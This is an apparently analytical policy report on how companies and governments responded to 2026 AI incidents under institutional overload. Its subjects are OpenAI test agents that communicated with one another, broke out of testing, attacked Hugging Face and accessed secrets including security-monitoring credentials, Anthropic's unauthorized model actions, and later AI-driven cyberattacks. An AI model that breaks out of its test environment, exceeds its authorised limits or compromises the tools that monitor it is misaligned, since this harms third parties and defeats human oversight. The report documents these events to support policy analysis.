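If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June and OpenAI had kept such tests closed until it understood the agents' behaviour, the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later would probably not have happened. The report says that leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents communicating with one another.

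Staff investigated the alert without a backlog, but their decision turned out to be wrong. They may have misread an unfamiliar event, or they may have had too many other alerts to consider this one for long. The record would look the same either way. Telling which happened would require knowing how many alerts the team handled that week and how long it spent on this one.

The outside review was not designed to answer this question. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day OpenAI resumed its tests, ten days after the on-call staff decided to let the first test continue.

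The agents also damaged OpenAI's means of responding. They broke into the company's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from one of its security monitoring tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most emergencies in the earlier case histories only used up response capacity, although Hurricane Maria also disabled the local government that would have led the response.

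### What the response cost

According to California's later lawsuit, the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. The company's security team then spent two weeks dealing with the aftermath, according to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

OpenAI mainly lost time. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according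 to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By November GPT-6.2 Astra was reportedly delayed as well, though Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI has not confirmed any link to the incidents.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is evidence against the simplest version of the overload hypothesis. While OpenAI was dealing with Australia, the American websites and its own backlog of old incidents, it still tested the model, noticed a problem and held back the release. The earlier emergencies may have helped by making people more alert to agents that exceed their instructions.

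By the end of August, Anthropic had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams had stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who normally work on pre-training also took on security work. Each team had to meet set criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Anthropic also reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

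Anthropic halted the evaluations because the tests themselves had become dangerous, not because it had no one free to run them. The halt still resembles what the overload hypothesis would predict, since an emergency interrupted the testing of frontier models and, for several weeks, outsiders learned less about what the models could do.

The delay to Anthropic's next model, announced on 30 November, was a different kind of decision, because the company had had four months to think. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the staff Anthropic had moved to safety in recent months would stay there indefinitely, whereas the engineers reassigned in August were due to return. She also reports that the company may extend the pause if it isn't satisfied by January. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend,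 which might cast doubt on Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown.

Amodei called Anthropic's recent postponements "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. The delays may still hurt the company later if customers leave for a rival's better model. In September, Fortune (2026) had described both companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers this way.

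The two companies' responses support the view that crises build capacity. Both added people, money or rules for safety within weeks, mostly at the expense of product development. OpenAI also set up a round-the-clock response system and let four outside groups, including METR, into its internal systems, though it can withhold material from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to employees'. FEMA's gains did not outlast public attention, and it is too early to know whether these will.

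### Washington's informal controls

The US government restricted frontier models before the public knew about any of these breaches. In June the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspension covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lasted several weeks. After officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, OpenAI delayed its full release and split it into restricted tiers.

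*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions within weeks. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than rules made under a statute.

The administration made these decisions quickly, so it had time to act on frontier AI and at least some legal power to do so. But it relied on export controls, which are designed to control who may have access to a technology. They are poorly suited to governing how a company tests a model internally, which is where the summer's incidents began. Because officials settled the matter by negotiation, they left no published standard for the next case, and the same few people will have to start again when it arrives.

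The administration's other measures depend on the companies' consent. An executive order in early summer invited developers to submit new models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz point out that the review is voluntary and doesn't cover open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to police themselves.

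### The EU's first requests

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company can face a fine for giving the office wrong or misleading information.

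The AI Act generally exempts research and tests that take place before a model's release in Europe, which made the incidents harder to deal with. A Commission official told reporters, in remarks quoted by Punto Informatico, that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on sale. The companies could take this dispute to court.

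In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. It was still assessing the replies when Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might begin in December or January. That would be about five months after OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's annual sales.

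The EU's AI Office had little capacity to respond to the incidents. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to The Indian Express, and a 60-member scientific panel that advises on frontier models was appointed only in June. Legislators have amended the AI Act to provide more resources.

The same 40 people sent their first requests 27 days after they gained the power to do so, but took until October to ask about the incidents, where it was unclear whether the law applied. This suggests that legal uncertainty, rather than a lack of staff, explains the delay, although the comparison isn't perfect because officials could draft the August requests before the power took effect.

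Commission President von der Leyen called a meeting on 4 September to discuss the EU's priorities. She and her commissioners left it without deciding whether to tighten regulation if other countries would not do the same, and they planned more discussions for later in the year. More staff could have given them better estimates of the economic cost, but they would still have had to decide whether to accept it.

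### Incidents that involve several AI systems

The EU also has to decide what counts as a reportable incident. Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving AI in high-risk settings such as power grids. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by one system.

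They give the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed up prices although no company had told them to cooperate. No single algorithm had failed, so it is unclear who would report the problem. They also describe a cyberattack in which the attackers split their work into small requests that each looked innocent to the AI system carrying them out. They want the guidelines to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over several events, and they ask for confidential reporting channels for users, researchers and whistleblowers.

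The hundreds of agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face ran on two different models, but OpenAI operated all of them. One company could therefore work out what had happened, and even then it took weeks. If the agents had belonged to five companies, each might have seen only an odd fragment in its own records and had no reason to report it. The regulator would then have to find the connection, which would be a lot to ask of a unit of 40 people.

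Frontier developers have a separate duty to report incidents to the EU immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, and this duty may matter more for them than Article 73. It depends on the same disputed question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The guidelines were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed some of the Act's rules on high-risk uses.

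### The testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known of the government bodies that test frontier models. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, over twice the size of the EU's safety unit in 2026. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with fewer resources; Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. In August, Anthropic alone temporarily reassigned 150 engineers, almost four times the size of the EU unit.

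Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute for testing before its release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model. Companies give the institute access voluntarily, so it could not insist, and doubling its staff would not have changed this. This was the clearest case in 2026 of an institution lacking authority. In the same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal framework "patchy and confused" and recommended giving the institute a basis in statute. The government had hinted at an AI bill for some time but had not yet published a consultation.

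### Overload, authority or will

In the US Congress, the delay began before the summer's emergencies. In April, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, read Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too dangerous for the public. She approached Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that day, and the two quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later there was still no vote in sight. According to The Indian Express, some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, others didn't want to restrict an industry that President Trump wanted to leave unregulated, and lobbying was intense.

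Lawmakers' limited capacity played some part. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sits on several AI and cybersecurity subcommittees, told Sanger and Volz that the speed of AI development made it hard for lawmakers to keep up, and no single committee is responsible for the subject. But members who put off a bill because of an upcoming election would do so even in a year without emergencies.

The evidence of unwillingness is stronger in the executive branch, because it comes from people inside it. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the federal cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said that technology executives call the president when they dislike a potential policy, which is then changed or dropped. In September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, and he said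 he had none. Current officials may see things differently from Garcia, but his account also explains why staff who wanted to do more did not.

California has shown that a government can sue an AI developer under existing law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued the company on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which was written for AI. The complaint describes the attack as one of at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoena with little more than public material. OpenAI says that it has investigated openly and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has.

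The federal government could have tried something similar. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law and can act against unfair business practices. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). So federal regulators were taking some action, though the White House was promoting voluntary commitments at the same time.

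California's example doesn't prove that authority was sufficient, because no court has tested the allegations and a lawsuit that takes years can't stop a dangerous test next week. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that stretching old laws in this way adds to a "regulatory debt", much as hasty shortcuts in software make every later change harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency with its own powers, partly because they say the United States has no public body with deep technical and legal expertise in this field.

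The best evidence for overload comes from OpenAI. It told Hugging Face within a day in July, in the first such case, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach in August and September, when it had a large review under way. The priority formulas predict this pattern, since a growing load mostly delays less urgent cases. The Medicare breach was an obvious case to leave until later because it was two months old and OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or still had access.

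The same facts fit a company that thought the case unimportant. The work also seems to need few staff. If each of the 80 incidents in California's complaint took one investigator two weeks, the whole set would take 160 weeks, or about three people working for a year, and a company as large as OpenAI could find three people. If there was a shortage, it was more likely among the few executives who had to approve a message to a foreign government.

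OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, whatever the state of its investigation. This will help show whether policy or overload caused the 29-day delay. If policy was the cause, notices should now go out quickly even when several incidents happen at once, but if they are late at those times, overload will be the better explanation.

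## Observation: the outages and cyberattacks of November 2026

In November 2026 the United States had a week much like the invented one. Between the 12th and the 17th, Microsoft's email service, the air traffic control network, the country's largest bank and a classified intelligence network all had serious failures. Around the same time, hackers were using AI tools to break into government computers. Unlike the AI developers whose agents escaped from tests in the summer, these hackers intended harm. Officials had to work out which events were attacks while the public asked the same question.

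### Six days of failures, and the attacks around them

| Event | When | Stated cause | Attack? | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email and Teams outage | 12–13 November | Dormant software bug, extra traffic, failed safeguards | No, according to Microsoft | None, according to Microsoft |
| Nationwide halt to flight departures | 13 November | Bad installation of a router | No evidence of one | No evidence of any |
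| Chase payment delays | 16 November | Software bug | No, according to the bank | None reported |
| National Security Agency network failure | 17 November | Systems did not restart after a security patch | No sign of one | Indirect: researchers had used AI to find the flaws |
| Breaches at US federal agencies | Disclosed by 1 December | Break-ins by hackers | Yes | Confirmed at some civilian agencies |
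| Breach at the UK Department for Work and Pensions | Late November | Break-in by hackers | Yes | Yes, according to the prime minister |

The Microsoft outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) describes three causes. An update in July had left a bug in the servers that direct network traffic, but the bug did no harm until newer machines increased the load. About 15 hours before the outage, the meeting software Teams switched back to the servers that also handled email. Safeguards that should have contained the problem then failed, so whenever some servers went down, their traffic moved to the rest and overloaded them. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and staff at the US House of Representatives said the outage ended a day of legislative work.

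Just over four hours after Microsoft's outage ended, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped all departures. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed old equipment and made the network unstable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. Controllers safely landed the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air, using the radar and radio that still worked. Departures resumed after four hours and 45 minutes.

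The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained the failure to a House subcommittee on 1 December. According to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, a technician for the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line, and "ultimately forced it through". The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

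On Monday 16 November, a software bug slowed payments at JPMorgan Chase and delayed transfers between Chase and other banks, according to the Associated Press' *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released that day.

On Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, lost the use of NSANet, the internal network its staff use for classified information. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that the agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that some systems had not come back after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used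 by a large share of websites, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*.

### Where AI's role is confirmed

According to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), by 1 December the departments of Defense, the Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture had all disclosed breaches within a few weeks. The CIA, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the federal courts had also disclosed breaches in that time.

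On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of essential services, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI-driven attack tools. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure companies. With tools such as Artex and Cairn, a hacker describes a goal in ordinary words and AI agents carry out many of the steps. CISA says the tools exploit the same weaknesses as before but let hackers work faster and attack more organisations. Canadian officials handled cases where hackers gained high-level access to cloud systems less than three hours after choosing a target.

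The CISA notice confirms that hackers used AI against some federal agencies, but CISA did not name them, and its spokesperson would not say how many there were. The notice covered only civilian agencies in the executive branch, so it can't establish that AI played a part in the breaches at the Pentagon or the federal courts. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* calls the CIA breach AI-powered, but a press description is weaker evidence than an official finding.

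The British government took services offline after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham described it as an AI attack that apparently had not exposed personal data, TechRadar reports. He presumably had advice from investigators, but a published technical analysis would be stronger evidence than his statement.

The suspicion that AI caused the outages has mostly not held up. *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) reports that people online blamed a new AI tool for managing air traffic on the evening of the ground stop, and that its maker denied any connection. Bedford later said that investigators had found nothing related to AI. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a statement that NDTV Profit's *Recovery Is Underway* (2026)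 reproduces.

### Whether outages had become more common

On 18 November Rob Karas, a CISA official whose branch looks for weaknesses in organisations' systems, told a conference that his team had found network outages the previous week were up "a little bit", but not significantly, compared with the 52 weeks before (MeriTalk, 2026). If he is right, much of the change that week was in how closely people were watching for outages.

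Increased attention from reporters can create an apparent cluster of outages. Suppose that outages big enough for national news happen at random, once every two weeks on average. By the Poisson formula, a week with four or more would come about once in 11 years. If reporters also began to cover smaller outages, so that the average rose to one a week, such a week would come about once a year. The coverage shows some sign of this. Tucker and Toropin's report on the NSA also lists an outage at United Airlines and another that affected Apple's music service and app store. In a quiet month, few editors would have connected the Apple outage with national security. In Eisensee and Strömberg's study, other news crowded out coverage of disasters, but here each outage seems to have made the next one more newsworthy.

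Karas's comparison is limited because he gave no figures and because a simple count gives a nationwide ground stop the same weight as a fault at a small internet provider. The Los Angeles Times reported that the November ground stop was only the third nationwide one in 25 years. The number of outages may have been ordinary, but Karas acknowledged that the largest two were unusual in size.

Karas's finding is also compatible with CISA's notice twelve days later, because he counted outages, while the notice concerned break-ins. Break-ins could double without changing the number of outages, since a hacker who only copies files doesn't cause one, and outages can have other causes, such as a botched router installation.

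The best evidence that break-ins increased comes from companies that help the victims. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases in October, many between 30 and 100 percent. Kroll handled 72 percent more incidents than a year earlier and Booz Allen Hamilton 27 percent more, while Cisco handled more than double its 2026 average.

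Security companies benefit from alarm, so their less alarming reports are more credible. Sophos and Huntress reported no increase over October 2025. Rapid7's count rose by 41 percent, but the number of severe incidents stayed level, and one of its vice-presidents doubted that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. The number of attacks probably rose a good deal, but the number of disasters may have risen much less.

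### Telling a fault from an attack

Brest (2026), in *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions*, observes that an outage and an attack can look the same at first. In both cases, screens freeze and nobody knows why. In 2023, a failure that grounded flights across the country raised fears of a cyberattack until the FAA found that contractors had deleted files by mistake.

The November ground stop shows how long it can take to establish the cause of an outage. On the first evening the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said there was no indication of a threat. The next day the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, still couldn't say whether the installer or the router was at fault (Iseminger, 2026, *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause*). On 15 November the FAA blamed excessive traffic on old equipment and named sites in Arkansas and Texas as possible sources, according to Military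 Aerospace. The FAA didn't give a preliminary root cause until 1 December, and the next day Duffy asked for an independent investigation.

The NSA, which employs some of the government's best hacking experts, also seems to have been unsure of its position. According to CNN reporting relayed by Attack of the Fanboy, the agency first told headquarters employees on a voicemail line to arrive at staggered times, then announced a return to normal work. By Tuesday night, the agency had closed the campus to most of them until further notice.

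A wave of real attacks makes every unexplained fault harder to dismiss. In a quiet year a bank's software bug concerns the bank and its customers, but in November FBI officials and senior cabinet members had to comment on such failures. In the invented week, the federal cybersecurity agency likewise had to treat the bank outage as its own problem until someone ruled out an attack. During such a wave, investigators' workload depends on how many failures look suspicious, even if few turn out to be attacks.

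Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, thinks people worry too much about the causes of outages and that what matters is whether services can carry on (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). He is right about hospitals, because paper records help whether a hacker or a bug has disabled the computers. But investigators still need to know the cause, because a hacker may remain inside the network after service returns, while a faulty router does no more harm once it is disconnected.

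### Repairs that cause new failures

In October, researchers used AI to find flaws in PHP that had gone unnoticed for years, and on 21 October European governments took websites offline, according to The Business Times. Organisations everywhere then had to patch the flaws before hackers could exploit them. According to Clayton, the NSA lost its network because of such a repair, made in a hurry after a weakness was discovered, and not because of an attack.

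James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told constituents that many of the outages appeared to come from companies and agencies rushing to patch weaknesses that AI tools were finding, according to Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026). The known causes give this less support than he suggests, and only the NSA's failure clearly fits his explanation. Microsoft's bug dated from July and surfaced when the company added computing power. The FAA was replacing old copper lines as part of a long modernisation programme. Chase's trouble began with a software release, which may or may not have been a security fix.

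Even so, the mechanism is plausible, and it could get worse as AI tools find more flaws. Suppose a team has 200 hours a month to test patches before installing them. With 20 patches, it can spend ten hours on each, and one in a hundred breaks something. If AI tools find twice as many flaws, the team has 40 patches and five hours for each. If halving the testing time doubles the chance of a mistake, the expected number of failures quadruples, from 0.2 a month to 0.8. Each failure also takes staff away from testing, which makes the next one more likely. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's 18,000 repairs to its own systems suggest how quickly AI can add to the work.

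Delaying a patch is also dangerous. Federal agencies must now fix certain particularly dangerous flaws within three days, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). That is much longer than the three-hour break-ins Canadian officials described, but it may be too short to test a patch properly on an old system. Carpenter's study of drug approvals found a similar problem with deadlines, although the drug regulator could refuse a doubtful drug, while an agency with a dangerous flaw has no safe default.

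AI also finds flaws in systems that few people still know how to repair. In *What the hell is going on?*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade old computers that were not designed for modern threats.

Halting the installation of new routers after the ground stop was sensible, but it may prolong controllers' reliance on the equipment that failed. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the agency suspended further installations and, on more than 60 other routers, turned off the function that had caused the flood of messages. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, L3Harris had told lawmakers that only 69 of the 400 new routers it had installed were working, in a programme that will need more than 3,600.

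After a router also disrupted the air traffic network in November 2009, the FAA adopted procedures to make changes to the system safer. Bedford told the subcommittee that he didn't think the procedures had been effective. They may have prevented other failures that nobody noticed, but they didn't stop a technician from forcing through an installation that had already failed once.

### CISA's missing staff

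The agency that had to help with both the outages and the attacks had lost about a third of its staff. Walkinshaw says it shrank from nearly 3,400 employees to roughly 2,200 under the Trump administration. MeriTalk reports a loss of nearly 1,000, based on figures from a Senate hearing on 19 November. The starting number in a White House budget proposal was higher, at 3,732, but it was a count of positions, which probably included vacancies.

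Mullin, whose department includes CISA, said in June that the agency needed 2,800 people. By Walkinshaw's count, it had 79 percent of that number in November. When Walkinshaw asked for the current figure at a hearing that week, Mullin could not give one but said the agency had "not missed a mission".

CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left at the end of the Biden administration. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Trump administration removed one acting head in February 2026 after a series of scandals. Andersen took over. The Senate held its hearing for the current nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, six days after the ground stop. Asked whether he would seek a larger or smaller budget, he said he would have to study the agency's needs first.

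The White House later announced a hiring drive. CISA waived its usual hiring limits, hired more than 200 people for its most important roles and expects to hire over 400 more in the coming months, IBTimes UK reports. A separate programme has hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies to secure government systems, and President Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies to lead the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy. If Walkinshaw's figure doesn't already include the first 200 recruits, the drive would bring CISA to the 2,800 staff Mullin wanted.

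Before the emergency, the government had already begun to rebuild what it had cut. Andersen had announced plans for 300 recruits earlier in 2026, and in June Mullin said that hiring about 600 people could take a year. By September, about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance, a backlog that money alone would not clear quickly. Recruits who join in the spring will be too late to help with an attack in November, but they may help with a later one.

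The administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate about 867 CISA positions. Officials argue that the agency should concentrate on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and LoSapio told senators that more money doesn't necessarily mean more security. Some of the eliminated work, such as support for local election officials, would not have helped in November. But as with FEMA, political leaders chose the shortage before the emergencies arrived. If CISA was overloaded, the cuts were a large part of the reason.

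### Victims turned away

Judging whether CISA was saturated would require knowing how many organisations asked it for help, how many got none, how long the rest waited, and what work it postponed. CISA's notice gave no count of incidents, as MeriTalk points out. Before the cluster, industry leaders and state and local officials had told a senator of "reduced responsiveness and support" from the agency, but these complaints don't measure its performance. In August, members of Congress asked GAO, the audit agency that studied FEMA, to find out what the cuts had done.

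Private firms have been more open. Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli security company Sygnia, told Reuters that on 29 October his firm turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, says firms like his are declining most organisations that ask for help, according to the Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. These firms are saturated in the strict sense, and as in Erlang's formula, the requests they turn away leave no backlog.

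The firms help customers with existing contracts first. This rule is simple and lets the firms keep their promises, but it doesn't account for how much harm each victim faces. A town council without a contract would have to wait behind a company with a minor breach.

Requests for help can also rise faster than attacks. If firms accept half of the victims who call and each victim keeps calling until one agrees, victims make two calls on average. If firms accept only one in five, victims make five calls on average, and total requests rise by a factor of 2.5 even if the number of breaches stays the same. This could explain part of the threefold rise in requests that the cloud security company Wiz reported. It would not explain the fivefold rise at GuidePoint Security, because those calls came from its regular customers.

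Workload can also grow when the number of incidents does not. Sophos had no more cases than a year earlier, but its billable hours rose by 23 percent. The same increase would take a team from 80 percent of its capacity to 98 percent, where the queueing formulas predict long delays.

### Frontier AI in the same weeks

Some decisions about frontier AI went ahead during the outages and cyberattacks. California sued OpenAI on the day that Chase's payments slowed, and Anthropic announced the delay to its next model on the day of CISA's notice. Neither California's lawyers nor Anthropic's executives were responsible for restoring flights or bank transfers, so their decisions are weak evidence about people who had to handle both the disruptions and AI.

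The overlap was greater in the White House. Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser. When NSANet failed, he was travelling in Asia with the president, who had meetings planned with the leaders of China and Russia, and he had to reassure reporters that a string of unrelated failures at home were not attacks. There is no evidence that an urgent question about a frontier model reached the White House that day, but if one had, Rubio would already have been dealing with the trip and the failures at home.

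CISA had a smaller decision of this kind pending. At the November conference, Karas described asking an AI system to take apart a web application. It found a way to run its own commands on the computer, and three testers with 60 years of combined experience could not work out how. He said his team was "still trying to figure out how many resources to put on that". Investigating such results could teach the government a lot about what AI systems can now do, but the priority formulas predict that an agency will postpone this kind of work when emergencies arrive. Even without emergencies, though, a result that three experts could not explain might have taken weeks to investigate.

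## Exercises, laboratory experiments and forecasts

Laboratory researchers and the organisers of crisis exercises can choose how much participants must handle at once, whereas nobody can rerun November 2026 with half as many outages to see whether CISA's staff would have decided differently. However, volunteers and role-players don't face the real consequences of their decisions. Forecasts concern real institutions, but they are about events that haven't happened yet.

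### Time pressure and divided attention

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) had people choose between gambles under various time limits. With a little less time, people worked faster. With much less, they changed their method, looking at only part of the information and comparing the gambles feature by feature instead of weighing up each one as a whole. Computer simulations showed that this could be sensible, because a simple rule can lead to better choices than a thorough one that people don't have time to finish.

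A safety reviewer who has one day instead of a month could likewise run only the most informative tests, but may not know which those are. The experimenters had written every prize and its probability on the screen, and nobody has such a list of outcomes and probabilities for a new AI model.

Strayer and Johnston (2001), in *Driven to Distraction*, found that people talking on a phone during a simulated driving task missed about twice as many traffic lights and reacted more slowly to the ones they noticed. Hands-free phones were no better, so the conversation itself must have taken up attention. Unlike a driver, a ministry can give two emergencies to two teams, so the result applies best to a minister or chief executive whom nobody can replace.

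Leroy (2009), in *Why Is It So Hard to Do My Work?*, found that people who had to leave one task unfinished kept thinking about it and did worse on the next. Virtamo's queueing model assumes that staff resume interrupted work exactly where they stopped, and Leroy's result suggests that this is too optimistic for an evaluation that emergencies keep interrupting. But these experiments took hours at most, so they can't show how weeks of overload affect people or how much an office would learn in that time.

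Groups in laboratory experiments can also fail to act when they have plenty of time. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites games in which players pay into a common fund, and a disaster costs everyone money if the total falls short of a threshold. When the players don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse because each player expects the others to hold back, even though everyone understands the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI companies that disagree about how close the danger is could fail to agree on a slowdown for the same reason, even if no other crisis were distracting their chief executives.

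### Groups under threat

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that people, groups and organisations react to threats in similar ways. They take in less information, control passes to fewer people at the top, and they fall back on whatever they have done most often. This helps if the threat resembles an old one, as when a fire crew follows its drill, but does harm if the threat is new. The article brought together earlier research and reported no new experiment.

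If they are right, an AI company under threat is likely to be good at repairing a security flaw but bad at judging a kind of behaviour it has never seen. It is also likely to send more decisions to its leaders when they have the least attention to spare. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff treated an alert as a normal effect of a cybersecurity test, and Services Australia handled an AI agent's break-in as a minor software flaw. Ordinary habit explains both responses, though they resemble rigidity, because neither group seems to have felt threatened.

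Later experiments support only part of the thesis. In *Group Decision Making Under Threat*, Gladstein and Reilly (1985) watched teams of management students play a business game called Tycoon. Threat narrowed the information that teams used but did not concentrate control among fewer members. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) found that stress made even high-status members more willing to listen to their teammates. Neither study compared one threat with several at once.

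### Nineteen international crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making During International Crises*, used historians' accounts to score how American presidents and their advisers had handled 19 crises since the Second World War. They looked for seven faults, such as considering too few options, ignoring the risks of the preferred one and making no plan in case it failed. Outside experts rated how each crisis turned out. Crises handled with more faults tended to end worse for American interests and for international peace.

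This supports one link in the overload hypothesis, from careless procedure to bad results, but it doesn't show that overload causes careless procedure. Some of the 19 groups made few mistakes despite great pressure, so pressure doesn't make bad procedure inevitable. Historians may also search harder for mistakes when a crisis ended badly, which would exaggerate the pattern. David Welch, a political scientist, later disputed the scores for the Cuban Missile Crisis.

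For each case, a researcher could add a count of the other crises that the same leaders faced in the same weeks. The count for the Cuban crisis would be at least one, because China attacked India during it, in October 1962. President Kennedy left much of the American response to his ambassador in Delhi, John Kenneth Galbraith. With 19 cases, though, a researcher could detect only a very large effect.

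### Exercise Cygnus

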